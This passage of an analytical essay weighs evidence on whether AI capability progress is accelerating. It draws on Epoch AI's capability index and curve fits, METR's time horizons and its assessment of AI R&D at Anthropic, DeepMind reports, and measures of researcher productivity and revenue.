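Several findings would count against the reply that good prediction leads to understanding. One would be that interventions changed what a probe reads but not the model's output, since the board would then be a by-product. Li and colleagues found that the output did change. Another would be a model that predicts almost perfectly in a wide range of new cases using only local rules. The orbit model comes fairly close, and a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT, cited by Vafa and colleagues, also describes that model as a bag of heuristics. Heuristics can still combine to produce an accurate board,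 so the question is how accurate it remains when conditions change.

Evidence that better predictors don't contain better models of their subject would also count against the reply. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello model on roughly 110,000 expert games. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of board squares wrong. Both error rates were higher than for the first model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but researchers could test many more because they know the true Othello board after every move. They couldn't do the same for most of what a chatbot talks about, because nobody can write down the correct structure for a probe to look for.

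## Whether capability gains are accelerating and whether learning speed explains it

Learning speed is a property of a single model, whereas acceleration requires the rate of improvement to rise across a series of models.

Suppose the best model's score on some index rises by 15 points a year, from 100 to 145 over three years. Progress is fast but isn't accelerating, even if every model in the series masters a new game in ten moves. If the score rises by 30 points in the fourth year, progress has accelerated. If it then keeps rising by 30 points a year, progress accelerated once and has been steady since. Yearly gains of 15, 30 and 60 points would mean that the rate keeps climbing. After only one year at the higher rate, nobody can tell from the scores which of these two patterns will follow.

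### What could raise the rate

Developers have been increasing the computing power they use for many years, so this growth can explain why AI progresses but not why progress would accelerate. For progress to accelerate, computing has to grow faster than it used to, or something else has to change. The main candidates for that other change are better algorithms, more reinforcement learning, and AI systems that do part of the research.

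Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose computing also grows fourfold a year, for a combined effect equal to 24 times as much computing, and that each 24-fold increase adds 15 points to the index. Gaining 30 points in a year would then take two such increases, or 576-fold growth (24 × 24). If computing still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 144-fold that year instead of sixfold.

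Learning speed can affect capability gains most directly through better algorithms, which include training methods that get more out of each example. But if such methods improve by the same factor every year, the index keeps rising at the same rate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms could dominate whether progress is steady or accelerating, so his account doesn't show that it is accelerating.

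Reinforcement learning can speed up capability gains for a while because it started with a small share of computing. If total computing grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% in one year, its computing grows 40-fold. If its share rises to 50% the next year, its computing grows another 20-fold. After that, its share can at most double, so its computing soon grows no faster than the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, predicts that rapid recent progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. The gains could run out sooner if the standard reinforcement learning recipe mostly strengthens abilities that a model already has.

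AI systems that do research are the only candidate cause of acceleration that could reinforce itself, since better models would speed up work on still better ones. Whether the rate keeps rising depends on how much harder each advance is than the last. Suppose each 15-point gain lets a company do 1.5 times as much research in the same time. If each gain also takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the rate stays the same. If it takes only 1.3 times as much, each gain takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it takes twice as much, progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work.

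### How the two yardsticks work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a kind of formula that psychologists developed for exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets the formula out for a mathematics index built on the same plan:

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

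For a test with a difficulty of 150 and *a* = 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 27% for a model at 140, 50% at 150, 73% at 160 and 88% at 170. Each ten-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of success on this test by about 2.7, but it does not represent a fixed amount of useful work.

A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a gap between these two fields that persisted through most generations of Claude. A company that concentrates on fields with many benchmarks could raise its models' overall scores faster without improving them faster in every field.

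The time horizon replaces estimated difficulty with the time that people need. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR first combined three sets of tasks. One had 66 short software tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR fits a curve of the same S-shape to a model's results:

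$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

The time a person needs is *t*, and the horizon is *h*. When the two are equal, the chance of success, *p*, is 50%. The number *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but that it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.4, so doubling the length of a task from the horizon lowers the chance of success only from 50% to about 40%. Because the curve is so flat, a few extra successes on long tasks can raise the horizon by hours. METR put the upper limit for the model's horizon at more than 20 hours but thought that figure was probably noise, because its test set had few long tasks.

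A time horizon that doubles from one hour to two and then to four gains more hours each time, so steady doubling looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph. Researchers avoid this by measuring how long each doubling takes. METR's old estimate was one doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, so progress by this measure is roughly twice as fast as before.

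### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to past scores. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for all other models.

A flexible curve can nearly always follow past scores more closely than a line, so a close fit alone proves little. The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, they began with models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the following months, then added the next model and repeated. They chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over six months.

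They applied this to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with a jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the exact shape of the acceleration remains uncertain.

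A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. Still, the result is a useful warning, because the other three measures centre on mathematics and programming, two fields that developers have targeted and where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI says the acceleration may not extend to work whose quality is harder to check.

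In September, Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis and found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best scores over the two years since September 2024 fit a straight line. On this evidence, progress among the best released models sped up once, by a factor of more than two, and then continued at the new rate.

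The cause of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and dated a smaller change of 40% in the time horizon to October. These dates are imprecise, and several things changed together: companies did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and they used more computing on each answer. These changes could have raised capabilities without models becoming better at learning from a few examples, because developers had found a more productive way to train and run them.

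### Inside Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They had scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They measured progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish,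 METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute may still account for much of Anthropic's progress.

It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. This is a much weaker finding than the 1.9. METR had no decisive evidence about the role of AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. People at the company told METR that AI mostly assists researchers, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the gains of late 2025.

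Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also says AI is speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount is hard to state. METR's researchers write that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

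The visible scores also fit more than one explanation. Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than the earlier Opus models, appeared in the spring of 2026. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points quite well. On that reading the acceleration is real but smaller, because the jump came from a one-time move to a larger family. The result also depends on which unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that an earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest of them came to 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos could still explain the scores of the released models, but that the internal models rule this out.

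METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate afterward look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates rose further in recent months, and the AECI has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

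### One speed-up or two?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment written after METR's study, suggests that Anthropic may simply have been late to a speed-up that OpenAI had already gone through. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did in 2023, and they aren't. People rarely credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

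Epoch AI's published scores support much of this, based on only the first and last model in each period. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and by about 16 or 17 from then until April 2026. Anthropic's progress sped up while OpenAI's hardly did, although OpenAI's staff also had coding agents. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and these figures end before GPT-6 Astra.

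METR's finding about computing counts somewhat against the late-arrival explanation. If Anthropic had caught up by putting far more computing into training, METR should have seen the increase. But the company could have moved computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or learned to use it better, while the total grew as before. METR attributes much of the change in late 2025, the period nostalgebraist's explanation fits best, to other causes. If Anthropic was catching up, its rate should level off near 30 AECI points a year in 2026. If AI research is the cause, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies should see a second acceleration of their own.

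Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes a Google DeepMind report that found no significant speed-up by October 2026, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

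According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This need not contradict the October report. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress if the work has become harder by about the same amount. Things could also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken less precisely than a technical report requires. Until DeepMind publishes new figures for its index, the October finding is the better evidence. It shows, at least, that having AI write most of the code is not enough to double a company's rate of progress.

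All three companies have reasons to shape how they describe their pace, since a fast pace attracts investors and a controlled one reassures regulators. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a reason to prefer an outside reading of the data, even a heavily redacted one.

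### How much help researchers get

If AI is speeding up research, researchers should be getting more done. Measuring this has proved surprisingly difficult.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October. If the two figures measure the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a quarter. Nothing else about Anthropic's progress grew that much, so lines of code are evidently a poor measure of research.

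Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how an eightfold increase in lines of code affects a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, output more than doubles in every economic model he tried. Under one common assumption, that other work can partly substitute for coding, output grows by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is coding's share of the work. If that share is 40%, output grows 2.3-fold. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output grows 1.7-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

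People's own estimates of their productivity are no more reliable. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes an experiment in one hour instead of twelve may still wait three days for the chips to run it.

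A 2025 METR trial supports this caution (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract). In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

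METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tried to repeat such a trial. Developers held back tasks that they would hate to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. A trial without such tasks understates how much AI helps, and the understatement grows as people rely more on AI.

A METR survey published in May 2026 found more modest gains than the Slack polls at Anthropic. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and the increase in speed at 3 times. With the same wording for each date, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Those figures rise by about half in the first year and a quarter in the second, so respondents didn't expect the benefit to grow at an increasing rate. METR's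 own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had the 2025 trial in mind.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The technologist and author Ramez Naam objected in November 2026 that the work done inside companies improves more slowly than benchmark scores. If so, AECI scores could accelerate while AI's performance in practical use improves much more slowly.

METR's update to its time horizons supports part of the objection. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the older set. In one new task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, but METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical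 arguments, while their progress on coding remained exponential. Anthropic similarly reports that in its own laboratories, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is far behind them at choosing what to work on.

This matters for acceleration as well as for ordinary offices, because choosing a research direction is part of building the next model. If AI makes experiments ten times faster to run but people still have to choose and interpret them, that human work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project takes four days of choosing and interpreting experiments and six days of running them. Cutting the six days to 0.6 shortens the project from 10 days to 4.6, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even with instant experiments, the project would take four days, or 2.5 times as fast as before.

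But showing that AI performance on real work improves more slowly takes at least two measurements of the same work at different times, so a lower score alone is not enough. On Epoch AI's office tasks, Claude Fable gained about 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's best model gained nothing. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, but 17 points in a month is not slow, even though the number of tasks done to the employee standard stayed at zero. A firm that counts only finished work it can use will see no progress for a long time and then a lot at once.

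Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool, so a benefit that arrives late may still be large. And METR found that its benchmark had sometimes understated the growth in practical effects, which is the opposite of Naam's complaint.

Revenue roughly reflects how much customers value the models. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter. He proposed watching whether growth would stay closer to its longer-term rate of tenfold a year. Fortune reported that third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and that quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. So far that looks more like the old trend than a lasting acceleration. Revenue also depends on prices, rivals and how many chips a company can get, so it is weak evidence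 about ability in either direction.

### From fast learning to acceleration

There is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, at least on mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. Concluding that models' fast and broad learning explains this speedup requires several further premises.

Broad learning makes models useful to the people who build them. A model that knows most programming languages and has read the research literature can write and run experiments, and it can pick up a laboratory's conventions from a few files in its prompt. Strong evidence supports this. But most of that usefulness comes from training, where models need many examples to learn, so it depends little on how fast they learn from a prompt.

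Useful models raise the rate of progress only if their help grows faster than research gets harder, and if the steps they can't do, such as choosing directions or waiting for computing, don't hold everything else back. METR judges, from evidence that few others can see, that both conditions have probably been met at Anthropic over the past year. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the result. At DeepMind, at least one of the conditions seems not to have been met in the period up to October.

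For the rate of progress to keep rising, each generation of models would have to speed up research by more than the one before, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. ECI scores for released models rose in a straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, which gives no sign of this. The faster growth in Anthropic's unreleased models might be the start of such a rise, or it might be a one-time step up at one company.

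Learning speed in the narrower sense could become more important if AI agents start to run research projects over weeks. An agent that learns from its failed experiments would waste less compute than one that repeats them. The doubling of learning speed reported for *EdgeBench* would be directly relevant if it held for research and wasn't explained by better general ability.

Epoch AI's trend can be used to check for acceleration without any company's private data. Extended to early December 2026, it puts the frontier at about 169 points, with a 90% chance that the next record-setting model scores between 165 and 175. One model above that range could be luck or a single large jump. If successive releases from several companies scored further and further above the trend, a second acceleration would be hard to deny, but explaining it would still require evidence from inside the laboratories.
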